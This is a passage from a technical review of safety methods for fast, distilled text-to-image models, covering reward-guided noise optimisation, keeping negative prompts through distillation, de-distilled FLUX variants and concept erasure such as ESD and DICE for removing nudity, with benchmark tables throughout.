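| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 25 | 25 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 50 | 39 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 30 | 50 |

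GenEval relies on an object detector that is not among the rewards, so these gains are not just an artefact of optimising those rewards. FLUX.1 schnell even scored higher than FLUX.1 dev's 0.68. In a user study, people preferred SD-Turbo's optimised images to its ordinary ones in 77% of comparisons.

The same idea is much harder to apply to a many-step model. Backpropagating through dozens of steps can make the gradients vanish or explode. An earlier method, DOODL, took 20 minutes per image on the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the same CLIP reward, ReNO took 10 seconds on SD-Turbo and improved the score four times as much.

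### What the search costs

Twenty seconds is fast for noise optimisation but slow for a few-step model, which people choose for its speed. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on SD-Turbo with an aesthetic reward. Limited to 13 evaluations of the generator, ReNO still took about 40 times as long as a single pass.

| Method | Generator evaluations | Seconds per image | Aesthetic score |
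|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 0.06 | 6.09 |
| Best of 32 images | 32 | 2.51 | 6.57 |
| ReNO | 13 | 2.42 | 6.52 |
| ZeNO, a search without gradients | 482 | 30.78 | 6.50 |
| Learned noise policy | 1 | 0.15 | 6.46 |

The second row weakens the case for the more elaborate methods, because generating 32 images and keeping the best took about as long as ReNO and scored slightly higher. The safety equivalent would be a filter that generates a new image each time it rejects one. If 90% of starting noises give an unsafe image for some prompt, all 32 attempts fail only about 3% of the time, but this rises to 72% if 99% of them do. Following a gradient would therefore be most useful where safe images are rare.

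A safety system could check each image with a detector and optimise the noise only when the detector flags the image. If it flagged 2% of images and each optimisation took 30 seconds, this would add an average of 0.6 seconds per image. Most users would notice no delay, but the operator would still need enough memory for backpropagation.

### Faster and more reliable searches

ReNO's length constraint does not ensure that the noise stays random. For example, rearranging the numbers in the noise to trace a letter of the alphabet would not change their overall length. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, prevent this by treating the noise as a sum of waves, none of which dominates in true random noise. They divide the wave strengths into blocks of 16 and require each block to have the total strength and energy expected of random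 noise. At every iteration, they project both the gradient and the noise onto the nearest values that meet these conditions.

On FLUX.1 schnell, 200 iterations of ReNO raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 7.06 in 232 seconds on an A6000 graphics card. Hwang and Sung's method reached 7.12 in 70 seconds and 8.91 in the same time as ReNO. PickScore, which they did not optimise, stayed about the same. On SDXL Turbo, 50 iterations of their method took about 20 seconds.

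All of this requires a reward with a gradient, and many safety tools don't provide one. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, for example, returns only yes or no, and an outside moderation service returns a score but doesn't give access to the network behind it. Chang and Ye's method, ZeNOVA, needs only the scores. It generates images from several random variations of the current noise and gives each variation a weight proportional to $\exp(R/\lambda)$, where $R$ is its reward. It then moves the noise towards the variations with the most weight. The variations are large at first and become smaller, and ZeNOVA occasionally tries completely new noise.

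On SDXL Turbo, ZeNOVA cut the error in the number of objects from 28.4 to 0.55, while picking the best of many images gave an error of 2.9. It also raised the score for legible text from 0.14 to 0.51. Chang and Ye tested different numbers of variations per iteration, using 25 iterations. The method worked well with as few as eight variations, but that still requires 200 images for each result.

With a yes-or-no detector, this kind of search gets no useful direction when every variation is unsafe, because all the variations receive the same weight in the average. ZeNOVA's wide early variations and jumps to new noise make this less likely, but the search is little better than repeated guessing until one of them finds a safe image.

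### Networks that propose better noise

Another way to save time is to search in advance. Shin and colleagues train a small network, the learned noise policy in the table above, to turn ordinary random noise into noise that tends to score well, while the generator stays frozen. It gave most of ReNO's improvement in 0.15 seconds. It also learned to produce images that compress into small JPEG files, a reward that has no gradient.

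In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) train a network to correct each noise sample individually. During training, the network tries several corrections to the same noise and learns from which ones score best. A version that did not receive the noise as input soon stopped improving, so a single correction per prompt is not enough.

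On SDXL Turbo, one correction raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02 with two network evaluations. The gradient-free search ZeNO reached 1.26 with 800 evaluations. Kim and colleagues reached 1.44 with 100 evaluations by generating 50 corrected images and keeping the best, so the learned correction also gives a search a better starting point.

The learned methods are faster than ReNO but less flexible. An operator who adds an exclusion has to retrain the noise network, whereas ReNO only needs a different reward. The learned methods also don't score images after training, so a separate detector would still have to catch their failures.

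### Tuning the weights instead

An operator who is going to train something anyway could use the reward to train the generator itself. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026) generate images with both the current model and a frozen copy of the original. They give high-scoring images more weight, then match each of the current model's images to similar high-scoring ones. Training moves the model's output part of the way towards these matches. The original model's images help to preserve variety, and the method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

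With GenEval as the reward, SDXL Turbo's score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the score of SANA Sprint, another one-step model, rose from 0.73 to 0.80. ReNO raised SDXL Turbo's score more without using GenEval as a reward, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, while the tuned model still needs one evaluation.

Changing the weights is more likely to damage the generator. When Wang and colleagues tuned SANA Sprint for HPSv2 with DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward into the weights, the HPSv2 score rose from 30.3 to 37.0 but GenEval fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Their own method raised HPSv2 less, to 32.5, but also raised GenEval to 0.75. Shin and colleagues saw similar damage from another direct tuning method and concluded that a frozen generator is safer. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters at least as much as whether the weights are frozen.

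### From preference to safety

The rewards in these experiments on few-step models covered aesthetics, human preference, correct composition, counting, legible text and file size, but not nudity or harm. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) appears to be the closest test of noise optimisation for safety. It uses a safety classifier's output to adjust the prompt embedding, the starting noise and the fresh noise that its sampler adds at each later step. A one-step model adds no later noise, so the method could adjust only the prompt embedding and the starting noise.

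A suitable score already exists. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Because decoding images and calling an outside service is slow, the paper trains a small network to predict the combined score directly from the latent. It uses this network to speed up reinforcement learning, but a noise optimiser could use it too, since the network would provide a gradient, which the moderation service does not.

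Adding a safety score to ReNO would still create a conflict that the published tests avoid, because ReNO's four rewards all favour images that fit the prompt. When someone asks for a nude, those rewards would push the image towards nudity while the safety score pushed it away. The operator would have to give safety much more weight, or score the fit against a cleaned-up version of the prompt. Na and colleagues showed on a four-step model that a harm score can guide few-step generation, but they changed the prompt embedding, which probably influences what the picture depicts more than the noise does.

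### Satisfying the detector without making the image safe

An optimiser exploits whatever raises the score, including the detector's mistakes. NudeNet detects particular body parts, so a plainly sexual image could pass if an object covers them. Keeping the noise realistic helps against strange artefacts, but it doesn't prevent realistic images that the detector misjudges.

Chang and Ye's results on SDXL Turbo show that two methods can score almost equally on ImageReward and still differ widely on PickScore, which also measures human preference. ORIGEN, a gradient-based method, raised ImageReward from 1.05 to 1.82, and ZeNOVA raised it to 1.81. On the same images, ORIGEN lowered PickScore from the unguided model's 22.9 to 21.2, while ZeNOVA raised it to 23.4.

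A safety test therefore needs an independent detector, as in Na and colleagues' four-step test. Even then, two detectors trained on similar images may miss the same unsafe ones.

### When the generator has no safe image to offer

Changing the noise only selects among images that the frozen generator can already produce for the prompt. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which follows from the distribution their network aims for:

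$$q^*(\varepsilon) \propto q(\varepsilon)\,\exp\!\big(r(G(\varepsilon))/\alpha\big)$$

Here $q$ is the ordinary noise distribution, $r$ is the reward, and a smaller $\alpha$ favours high rewards more strongly. Suppose a safe image has a reward of 1, an unsafe one has a reward of 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The odds of drawing noise that leads to a safe image are then multiplied by about 55. If 10% of the images for a prompt were safe before, 86% are safe afterwards. If 0.1% were safe, the share rises only to 5%. A smaller $\alpha$ would raise both figures, but no value of $\alpha$ can help if the share is zero.

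The results on harmless prompts are consistent with this. With ReNO, SDXL Turbo's GenEval score for counting rose from 0.45 to 0.68, but its score for placing objects correctly, which it rarely did, rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Eyring and colleagues suspect that their reward models are part of the cause, because these models assess composition poorly. But when Wang and colleagues used the GenEval score itself as the reward and changed the image generators' weights, SDXL Turbo's placement score still reached only 0.14, while SANA Sprint's rose from 0.54 to 0.73.

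Safe images are probably rarest for explicit prompts, and running a model for a single step may make them slightly rarer. Ziv and Sharif asked for an erotic photo of a woman and reused the same noise at different step counts. Cutting SD3.5 Large Turbo from eight steps to one raised the images' average CLIP similarity to "nudity" from 0.231 to 0.248. The increase is small, and we can't tell from an average how many starting noises still produce safe images for a given prompt. An experimenter could estimate that number by generating a few thousand images for each explicit prompt and counting the safe ones.

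## The case for keeping negative prompts through distillation

Most fast models ignore negative prompts because their developers trained them that way. Bria AI's *Fibo-lite* is typical. Bria first distilled classifier-free guidance (CFG) into its FIBO model so that users could skip the negative-prompt pass, which the company counts as a saving in computation. It then applied SCFM, the step-distillation method that Ziv and Sharif used on FLUX.1 dev.

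He et al. think a practical student model should keep both the guidance scale and the negative prompt. The teacher model can already follow a negative prompt, so the student could learn to do the same during distillation, and nobody would have to add negative prompting back afterwards.

### Why an adjustable scale is not enough

Some students take the guidance scale as an input and learn to match CFG with an empty negative prompt. For a given prompt, changing the scale only moves the prediction along the line through the empty-prompt and prompted predictions. If the user asks for a nude on a beach, a higher scale strengthens both the nudity and the beach, and a lower one weakens both, so no setting removes the nudity and keeps the beach. To do that, the student needs to take a second text as input and learn to match the teacher's CFG prediction with that text as the negative prompt.

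An ordinary generator has no input for a negative prompt alongside the main prompt, so the developer has to change the network as well as the training target. Alternatively, the student can keep making two separate predictions, as phased consistency models do. These models accept negative prompts but need two evaluations per step.

*Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty in training a student with two predictions. If training compares only the combined predictions, errors in the two branches can cancel. Suppose the positive prediction is off by 0.2 and the negative one by 0.4. At a guidance scale of 2, the combined error is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$, so training corrects neither error. At a scale of 4, the same errors combine to $4 \times 0.2 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.4$.

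In experiments by Li and colleagues, this did no harm when teacher and student used the same empty negative prompt, because both errors shrank together. It caused problems on FLUX.2 klein 4B Base when the teacher's negative branch also received a reference image that the student never saw. The positive error fell while the negative error grew, and the images drifted when the guidance scale changed. They fixed this by matching the positive prediction and the difference between the branches separately. A developer who gave the teacher a safety text as its negative prompt, and the student an empty one, might run into the same problem, but Li and colleagues did not test that case.

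### Training a one-step student with NASA

Nguyen and colleagues also used NASA, their attention-space subtraction method, to train one-step students. They started from SwiftBrush v2, a form of distribution matching that needs prompts but no training images. They then put a negative prompt in the teacher's CFG formula and had the student subtract that prompt's attention output at a random strength between 0 and 1.

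The student also needs to receive the negative prompt. With PixArt-α as the teacher, the student trained without negative prompts scored 30.34 on HPSv2, a measure of human preference. Adding negative prompts to the teacher alone lowered the score to 29.84, while also adding NASA to the student raised it to 30.61. A plausible reason is that, without NASA, the student receives corrections that depend on a prompt it is not given.

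The next table separates the effect of using NASA in training from that of using it during generation.

| Student's base model | No NASA | Generation only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 30.34 | 30.98 | 30.61 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.02 | 27.03 | 27.45 | 27.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.35 | 27.51 | 27.84 | 27.93 |

Training with NASA improved the images on all three, but it did little to strengthen the negative prompt's effect. Nguyen and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely the images matched the negative prompt. For PixArt-α, NASA during generation lowered this similarity from 0.09 to 0.06, and the student trained with NASA also reached 0.06. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the similarity fell by 0.02 with or without NASA training. The NASA-trained PixArt-α student worked well at a strength of 1, twice the usual setting, where the similarity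 fell to 0.05 and HPSv2 reached 31.21. Results at that strength are missing for the student trained without NASA, so it is unclear whether NASA training made the difference.

The negative prompts used in training described poor image quality, with terms such as "low resolution" and "bad photo". This may explain why the student's image quality improved but its ability to exclude unwanted content hardly did.

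### How PP-CFG works

Polarity-preserving CFG (PP-CFG), a method from He et al., gives the student a positive prompt, a negative prompt and a guidance scale. A frozen text encoder turns each prompt into a sequence of vectors. A small network, the mixer, then adjusts both sequences to suit the current scale and time.

The mixer converts the scale and the time into four extra tokens. These tokens gather information from a prompt through attention, and the prompt's own tokens then read the result. The mixer does this separately for each prompt, so neither text influences the other. It adds the resulting change $\Delta C$ to the original text vectors $C$:

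$$C^{\pm}_{\text{new}} = C^{\pm} + r(w)\,\Delta C^{\pm}, \qquad r(w) = \sqrt{\frac{w-1}{w_{\max}-1}}$$

With a maximum scale of 9, a scale of 3 applies half of the change and a scale of 9 applies all of it.

In CFG, the image features develop separately under each prompt, so each prompt is matched against different queries. The PP-CFG student has only one set of image features and loses these differences. The mixer can compensate for some of this loss by adjusting the text. If a matrix $A$ would have changed the query $q$, changing the key $k$ can produce the same match, since $(Aq)^\top k = q^\top (A^\top k)$.

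The image network then runs once per step. At each layer, the image attends to the positive and negative prompts separately, producing $Z^+$ and $Z^-$, and the layer uses NASA's formula to pass on $Z^+ - a\,Z^-$. In models with joint attention, each prompt updates its own text vectors, and the subtraction applies only to the image outputs. This prevents the leakage that Guo and Du needed masks to stop.

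In CFG, a negative prompt acts with strength $w-1$, which grows with the guidance scale $w$. In PP-CFG, the strength $a$ is fixed and the scale acts only through the mixer, so raising the scale does not necessarily strengthen the removal.

He and colleagues trained the image network and the mixer together, against a teacher that used ordinary CFG at randomly chosen scales. They applied the method to the video model Wan 2.1 with distribution matching distillation (DMD), and to Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image with both DMD and latent consistency (LCM) training. Training took about 200 GPU-hours for Wan but 10 or 11 for each Qwen-Image student, which is little enough compute for many operators to do the training themselves.

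However, the two models were trained very differently. Wan's student used a pool of negative prompts with a subtraction strength of 1, while the Qwen-Image students used only an empty negative prompt with a strength of 0.001. Because the Qwen-Image training didn't specify anything to avoid, the evidence that negative prompts still work after distillation comes almost entirely from video.

### Quality and speed

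On Qwen-Image, the extra controls did not make the student worse. DPG-Bench, shown in the table, measures how well an image follows a long, detailed prompt.

| Qwen-Image version | Steps | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 87.00 | 88.32 |
| LCM | 8 | 61.85 | 80.69 |
| LCM with external CFG | 8 | 81.94 | 87.02 |
| LCM with scale as an input | 8 | 81.64 | 86.90 |
| PP-CFG, LCM training | 8 | 82.39 | 87.05 |
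| DMD | 8 | 79.08 | 86.40 |
| DMD with external CFG | 8 | 80.72 | 86.71 |
| PP-CFG, DMD training | 8 | 80.22 | 86.98 |

PP-CFG's lead over the other guided LCM students is too small to be meaningful. Sergievskii and colleagues treated GenEval differences of less than about 2.8 points as unresolved in their own comparison of guidance methods. All the students scored below the teacher.

On Wan, PP-CFG scored 81.46 on VBench in four steps, compared with 80.13 for the 50-step teacher and 80.66 for an ordinary DMD student. However, the DMD student scored higher on visual quality, and another student, ASD, scored much higher on following the prompts.

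The scale input also worked better than external CFG. He and colleagues compared student and teacher videos made at the same scale, using a distance measure in which lower values mean more similar videos. At a scale of 3, the distance was 276 for PP-CFG and 387 for a DMD student with external CFG. At a scale of 7, the distances were 373 and 605, respectively. In one example, external CFG overexposed a miniature ship sailing across a cup of coffee, while PP-CFG kept it recognisable up to a scale of 9.

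PP-CFG generates a Qwen-Image picture in 2.9 seconds, compared with 21.2 for the teacher. The mixer and the second set of attention outputs add 137 milliseconds to the single pass at each step. Over eight steps that comes to 1.1 seconds, more than a third of the total.

### The part that carries the negative prompt

He and colleagues then removed parts of the Wan student and retrained it. They used 1,000 prompts, each for a video containing some object, and generated every video twice from the same noise. One run used a generic negative prompt about poor quality, and the other used a negative prompt that also named the object.

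| Version | Adjustable scale | Object absent, generic prompt | Object absent, object named | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PP-CFG | Yes | 2.2% | 21.2% | 81.46 |
| Without subtraction | Yes | 2.1% | 2.1% | 80.62 |
| Without mixer | No | 3.4% | 22.2% | 78.44 |
| Without time input | Yes | 1.5% | 17.8% | 80.12 |

Without the subtraction, the student kept its adjustable scale, but the object was absent from 2.1% of videos regardless of the negative prompt. The design guarantees this because the mixer keeps the prompts apart, and only the subtraction lets the negative prompt affect the image. Users of such a model could still adjust the guidance scale, but their negative prompts would have no effect.

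The version without the mixer is more informative, because it removed objects about as often as the full one. Subtraction alone seems to be enough for negative prompts, and the mixer's contribution is the adjustable scale and perhaps better videos. (The VBench scores compare a fixed scale of 3.5 with a scale of 9, so some of the quality difference may come from the scale.)

Even the full version removed the object from just over a fifth of the videos, and VSF, which needs no training, removed it from nearly as many on the same video model. These results seriously weaken the case for retraining.

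### Going back to the undistilled model

An operator who can accept slower generation may not need a new student, because some developers now publish the undistilled model alongside the fast one. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* recommends the base version for uses where control matters more than speed. The base version also produces more varied images than the distilled models. The company's product page, *FLUX.2 [klein]*, gives approximate generation times on a data-centre processor (GB200) and a consumer graphics card (RTX 5090).

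| Model | Seconds, GB200 | Seconds, RTX 5090 | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| klein 4B, distilled | 0.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| klein 4B Base | 3 | 17 | 9.2 |
| klein 9B, distilled | 0.5 | 2 | 19.6 |
| klein 9B Base | 6 | 35 | 21.7 |

The base models take 10 to 18 times as long as the distilled ones. An operator can't save much of this time by turning off CFG, because klein 4B Base follows prompts poorly without it. Sergievskii and colleagues ran the model for 30 steps instead of the recommended 50, which cuts the computation by 40%.

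Z-Image involves a similar trade-off. Tongyi-MAI promotes the undistilled version's strong response to negative prompts, but rates its visual quality as "high" and Z-Image-Turbo's as "very high". Turbo also went through reinforcement learning, which the undistilled model did not. An operator who switches from Turbo to the undistilled model therefore loses some visual quality as well as speed.

In return, the operator gets back the conditions that the older safety methods need. The model makes separate predictions for different texts, and it takes dozens of steps, which gives Safe Latent Diffusion's warm-up and momentum time to work.

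An operator could use the slower base model with a negative prompt to regenerate only flagged images, just as noise optimisation could be reserved for them. With klein 4B on an RTX 5090 and 2% of images flagged, this would add an average of about 0.34 seconds per image, plus the time the detector takes.

### Training the distillation out again

Black Forest Labs did not release an undistilled version of FLUX.1, so independent developers tried to make one. For nyanko7's *Flux-dev-de-distill*, the developer reversed the procedure of Meng and colleagues, using 150,000 images from the photo site Unsplash. The new model has no input for the guidance scale. Instead, its two predictions, combined by ordinary CFG, have to match FLUX.1 dev's single prediction at scales from 1 to 4:

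$$v_{\text{new}}(z,\varnothing,t) + w\,\big[v_{\text{new}}(z,c,t) - v_{\text{new}}(z,\varnothing,t)\big] \approx v_{\text{dev}}(z,c,t,w)$$

At a scale of 1, the left side equals the prompted prediction. Given that prediction, the left side at any other scale determines the empty-prompt prediction. Training over a range of scales therefore avoids the cancelling errors that Li and colleagues found. A negative prompt can then replace the empty one, as in any undistilled model.

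InstantX's *flux-dev-de-distill-diffusers* packages the de-distilled model with a working negative prompt and runs it for 24 steps. Each step takes two evaluations, so the total is 48, about the same as FLUX.1 dev's usual 50. InstantX found the resulting images somewhat worse than FLUX.1 dev's.

FLUX.1 schnell is harder to restore, because training must bring back its small steps as well as its second prediction. As ostris explains in *OpenFLUX.1*, extended fine-tuning removed most of the distillation, and the resulting model uses ordinary CFG at a scale of about 3.5. In *Confused about the need for CFG*, a user replied to stduhpf that the model accepts negative prompts and works with 20 or more steps. At two evaluations per step, that is at least 40 evaluations, compared with at most four for schnell. LibreFLUX, another attempt to restore CFG to schnell, also removed most of the tuning for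 attractive images. Its developer calls it "a lot uglier than base flux" in a description reproduced in PromptHero's *LibreFLUX GGUF (Schnell de-distilled)*.

All of these models restore negative prompting by giving up the speed that distillation provided. PP-CFG keeps most of that speed, which is the main argument for building negative prompting into the student from the start.

### A control that somebody has to use

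A negative prompt protects people only if whoever runs the model fills it in. On a hosted service, the operator can attach one to every request without letting users change it. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it blank, or name clothing in it to steer the model toward nudity. Two examples from He and colleagues show a negative prompt changing something the positive prompt had left open. In one, naming masculine features turned a masculine-looking firefighter into a feminine-looking one. A student that follows negative prompts well would probably follow harmful ones too.

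Before releasing the klein models, Black Forest Labs fine-tuned them to resist producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so it does not depend on deployers for its most serious concerns. It relies more on deployers for filters, which the licence requires for the 9B models but the company only encourages for the 4B ones.

Supporters of runtime control can reply that much of the content one operator wants to exclude is acceptable elsewhere. An anatomy publisher, a horror game and a children's drawing app need different exclusions, and fine-tuning the weights for the strictest of them would make the model less useful to the others. With a negative prompt, each operator can set its own exclusions and revise them the same day. The two approaches can also be combined. FLUX.2 klein 4B Base has some concepts suppressed in its weights, and an operator who runs it with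 CFG can still add a negative prompt to exclude other content.

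## The case for training safety into the distilled model

A developer can train a model's weights to exclude unwanted content, so that the exclusion applies whatever the surrounding software does and doesn't depend on someone filling in a negative prompt. Training is also an option for few-step models, whose short runs leave little room for outside control, because a developer can fine-tune any network, distilled or not.

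For open-weight models in general, *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who downloads the weights can delete the filters and guidance and run the generator without them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) likewise expect safety training to outlast defences that act during generation.

Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who fine-tune the model from their claim, since further training can in principle bring an erased concept back. FLUX.1 schnell's original weights are also public, so a company that erases nudity from the model today protects only its own service, and everyone else can still download the original. Only the developer can protect open weights, by erasing the concept before release.

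### How ESD makes a negative prompt permanent

Concept erasure fine-tunes or edits a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Many methods share the loss of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Let $v^*$ be the frozen original model, $v_\theta$ the copy in training and $c$ the concept, for instance "nudity". Ziv and Sharif write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \Big\| v_\theta(z,c,t) - \big[v^*(z,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big(v^*(z,c,t) - v^*(z,\varnothing,t)\big)\big]\Big\|^2$$

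The expression in square brackets is the formula for classifier-free guidance (CFG) with a guidance scale of $-\eta$, so ESD extrapolates from the empty prompt away from the concept, whereas CFG extrapolates towards it. ESD trains the model to produce this result directly when prompted with the concept, so generation needs no second prediction.

Suppose one number in the model's prediction is 0 for the empty prompt and 0.4 for "nudity". With $\eta = 1$, ESD fine-tunes the model to predict −0.4 for "nudity" instead. An idealised student with a built-in guidance scale of 3.5 starts with a prediction of 1.4 for "nudity", so its target is −1.4. Both models must move by $(1+\eta)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the concept and empty-prompt predictions. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts the same difference during image generation. ESD needs it only during training, but any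 error in it still ends up in the weights.

Ziv and Sharif also tested three other methods. EraseAnything, designed for flow-matching models, uses the ESD loss, adds a loss on the attention layers, and trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds a learned correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly calculates new weights for the layers that feed the text into the image network, without a training loop. SPEED refines UCE for erasing many concepts.

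### Erasure on teachers and students

Ziv and Sharif tuned these methods separately for each model. The table shows the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity after erasure, with the relative reduction from the undefended model in brackets.

| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Large Turbo | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX SCFM | FLUX.1 schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8.2% (−66%) | 15.0% (−53%) | 5.7% (−78%) | 8.4% (−74%) | 17.9% (−24%) |
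| EraseAnything | 14.8% (−39%) | 29.9% (−7%) | 8.2% (−68%) | 16.3% (−50%) | 16.1% (−32%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (−24%) | 22.5% (−30%) | 21.1% (−18%) | 27.8% (−15%) | 18.2% (−22%) |
| SPEED | 22.4% (−8%) | 28.9% (−10%) | 22.8% (−11%) | 30.8% (−6%) | 21.0% (−10%) |

ESD left almost twice as much nudity in SD3.5 Large Turbo's images as in its teacher's. Part of that gap existed before erasure, because the undefended student is less safe than its teacher. Relative reductions account for this difference and show a narrower problem than Ziv and Sharif describe. ESD and EraseAnything remove a smaller share of the nudity on the students than on their teachers, and for EraseAnything on Turbo the share is much smaller. UCE and SPEED do not weaken consistently, and on Turbo they removed a slightly larger share than on its teacher.

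UCE and SPEED were weak everywhere. They change how text enters the network and don't need noisy latents or the difference between two predictions, whereas the methods that lost strength fine-tune on both.

### What distillation changes

Ziv and Sharif tested whether training for speed and training for erasure push the weights in opposite directions, which would be a simple explanation. They began SCFM distillation on SD3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev, and every eight steps they also computed the ESD gradient for the same LoRA weights, without applying it. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed between −0.016 and 0.011, so they were nearly at right angles. A direct conflict would have given clearly negative values. However, the test covers only the first eighth of a mild form of distillation. The adversarial training behind Turbo and schnell might behave differently, but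 it was too expensive to repeat.

The strongly distilled students are also more sensitive than full-step models to small changes in both the weights and the noisy latent. A slight random change to the weights altered schnell's prediction 4.4 times as much as FLUX.1 dev's, and Turbo's 2.3 times as much as its teacher's. For FLUX SCFM the ratio was only 1.07. A fine-tuning step that suits a teacher could therefore be too large for a strongly distilled student.

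SLD is unreliable on these students because their concept direction $\delta$ has turned and lengthened, and ESD is meant to reverse that same direction. The direction changed most in schnell and much less in FLUX SCFM, where it had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with FLUX.1 dev's and was only about 1.4 times as long.

Predictions in all five models have lengths of roughly 650 to 800, so larger predictions do not explain the longer directions. $\delta$ is the difference between two nearly identical predictions, and its length is only 17.8 in FLUX.1 dev at a guidance input of 1. A small change in either prediction can therefore turn or lengthen $\delta$ considerably.

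Built-in guidance accounts for much of the length of $\delta$. Raising FLUX SCFM's guidance input from 1 to 5 lengthened $\delta$ from 18.6 to 90.2. Guidance explains the rotation less well, since guidance alone should only lengthen $\delta$.

If the extra length were the main obstacle, erasing at a guidance input of 1 should help. When Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything, the nudity rate after erasure rose from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX.1 dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on FLUX SCFM. The test does not rule out length, because a shorter direction also means a weaker push and they did not compensate for this, but it does make the rotation and the fragility seem more likely to be the main obstacle.

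This diagnosis only loosely fits the differences between models. ESD lost little of its effect on FLUX SCFM, whose sensitivity had changed least, and most of its effect on schnell, whose sensitivity had changed most. But EraseAnything's reduction fell from 68% to 50% on FLUX SCFM, even though that model's sensitivity had barely changed. Ziv and Sharif describe the experiments as diagnostic and leave the full causal explanation open.

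### DICE

Ziv and Sharif's own method, Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE), fine-tunes the finished student and does not need the teacher. It keeps the ESD loss and borrows EraseAnything's attention loss, which reduces how strongly the other tokens attend to the word "nude". It also makes two changes to suit few-step models.

One change in DICE is how it makes the noisy latents used for training. Fine-tuning methods usually run the model part of the way and train on the unfinished image. With a four-step model, this gives only a few noise levels, mostly high ones, where the student is most fragile and its concept direction most inflated. With a one-step model, it gives only pure noise. DICE instead has the frozen student generate a finished image of the concept, $x_0$, and mixes it with fresh noise, $x_1$, as flow-matching training does with real images. It samples the noise level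 uniformly between 0 and 1, so training covers the whole straight path from noise to image.

The other change is a loss that keeps the edited model close to the frozen student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \big\|v_\theta(z,c,t) - v^*(z,c,t)\big\|^2$$

The ordinary flow-matching loss would use $x_1 - x_0$ as the target here. A distilled student was trained on other signals and its predictions miss that target from the start, so training towards it would move the weights away from those distillation produced. DICE's version of the loss starts at zero and grows only as erasure changes the predictions.

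In the published formula, this loss and the ESD loss use the same concept prompt, so they pull against each other. If we ignore the attention loss and give $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ a weight of $\lambda$, the best compromise is

$$v_\theta(c) = v^*(c) - \frac{1+\eta}{1+\lambda}\,\delta$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this equals the empty-prompt prediction, whereas ESD alone would push the model's prediction for the concept to the opposite side of it. The preservation loss therefore also restrains an inflated $\delta$.

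A run takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one H100 graphics card. The table compares each student before and after DICE. The HPSv2 scores come from harmless prompts.

| Student | NudeNet | Nudity in at least one of five images | Stable Diffusion safety checker | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 32.3% → 3.2% | 58.7% → 12.3% | 66.5% → 43.1% | 28.74 → 28.30 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 23.5% → 4.6% | 51.9% → 17.0% | 56.2% → 26.9% | 29.09 → 28.87 |
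| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% → 5.3% | 63.9% → 18.9% | 70.7% → 42.2% | 27.81 → 27.74 |

By NudeNet's count, DICE removed between 81% and 90% of the nudity with little loss of quality. The rate left on Turbo was less than half the rate ESD left on the teacher. The results were less favourable by the safety checker, which still flagged 43% of Turbo's images, compared with 39% of the teacher's after ESD. The checker judges the whole image, so many of those still flagged may be suggestive without showing nudity. Human raters could settle this, but Ziv and Sharif used none, to avoid exposing people to explicit images.

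DICE also reduces violent content, though less well. The share of violent images fell from 56% to 22% on Turbo, from 60% to 32% on schnell and from 60% to 38% on FLUX SCFM. Prompts optimised to get past erasure still succeed fairly often, but less often against DICE than against the other methods.

Ziv and Sharif ran DICE only on few-step models, so it might be a better erasure method on any model. Their ablation gives some evidence on whether the two changes matter. Each cell shows the NudeNet rate and the HPSv2 score.

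| Version | SD3.5 Large Turbo | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DICE | 3.2%, 28.30 | 4.6%, 28.87 | 5.3%, 27.74 |
| Latents from the model's own partial runs | 2.7%, 26.52 | 8.0%, 27.94 | 1.3%, 26.50 |
| Ordinary flow-matching target | 12.5%, 27.72 | 10.3%, 28.84 | 6.0%, 27.53 |

Staying close to the frozen student accounted for most of the difference in safety on Turbo and schnell, while the straight-path latents mainly protected image quality. On Turbo and FLUX SCFM, the usual latents left less nudity than the straight-path ones, though this may be partly because the images were damaged. This result doesn't fit well with the diagnosis, which would predict weaker erasure from latents where the concept direction is at its worst.

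### Training on the latents a model meets

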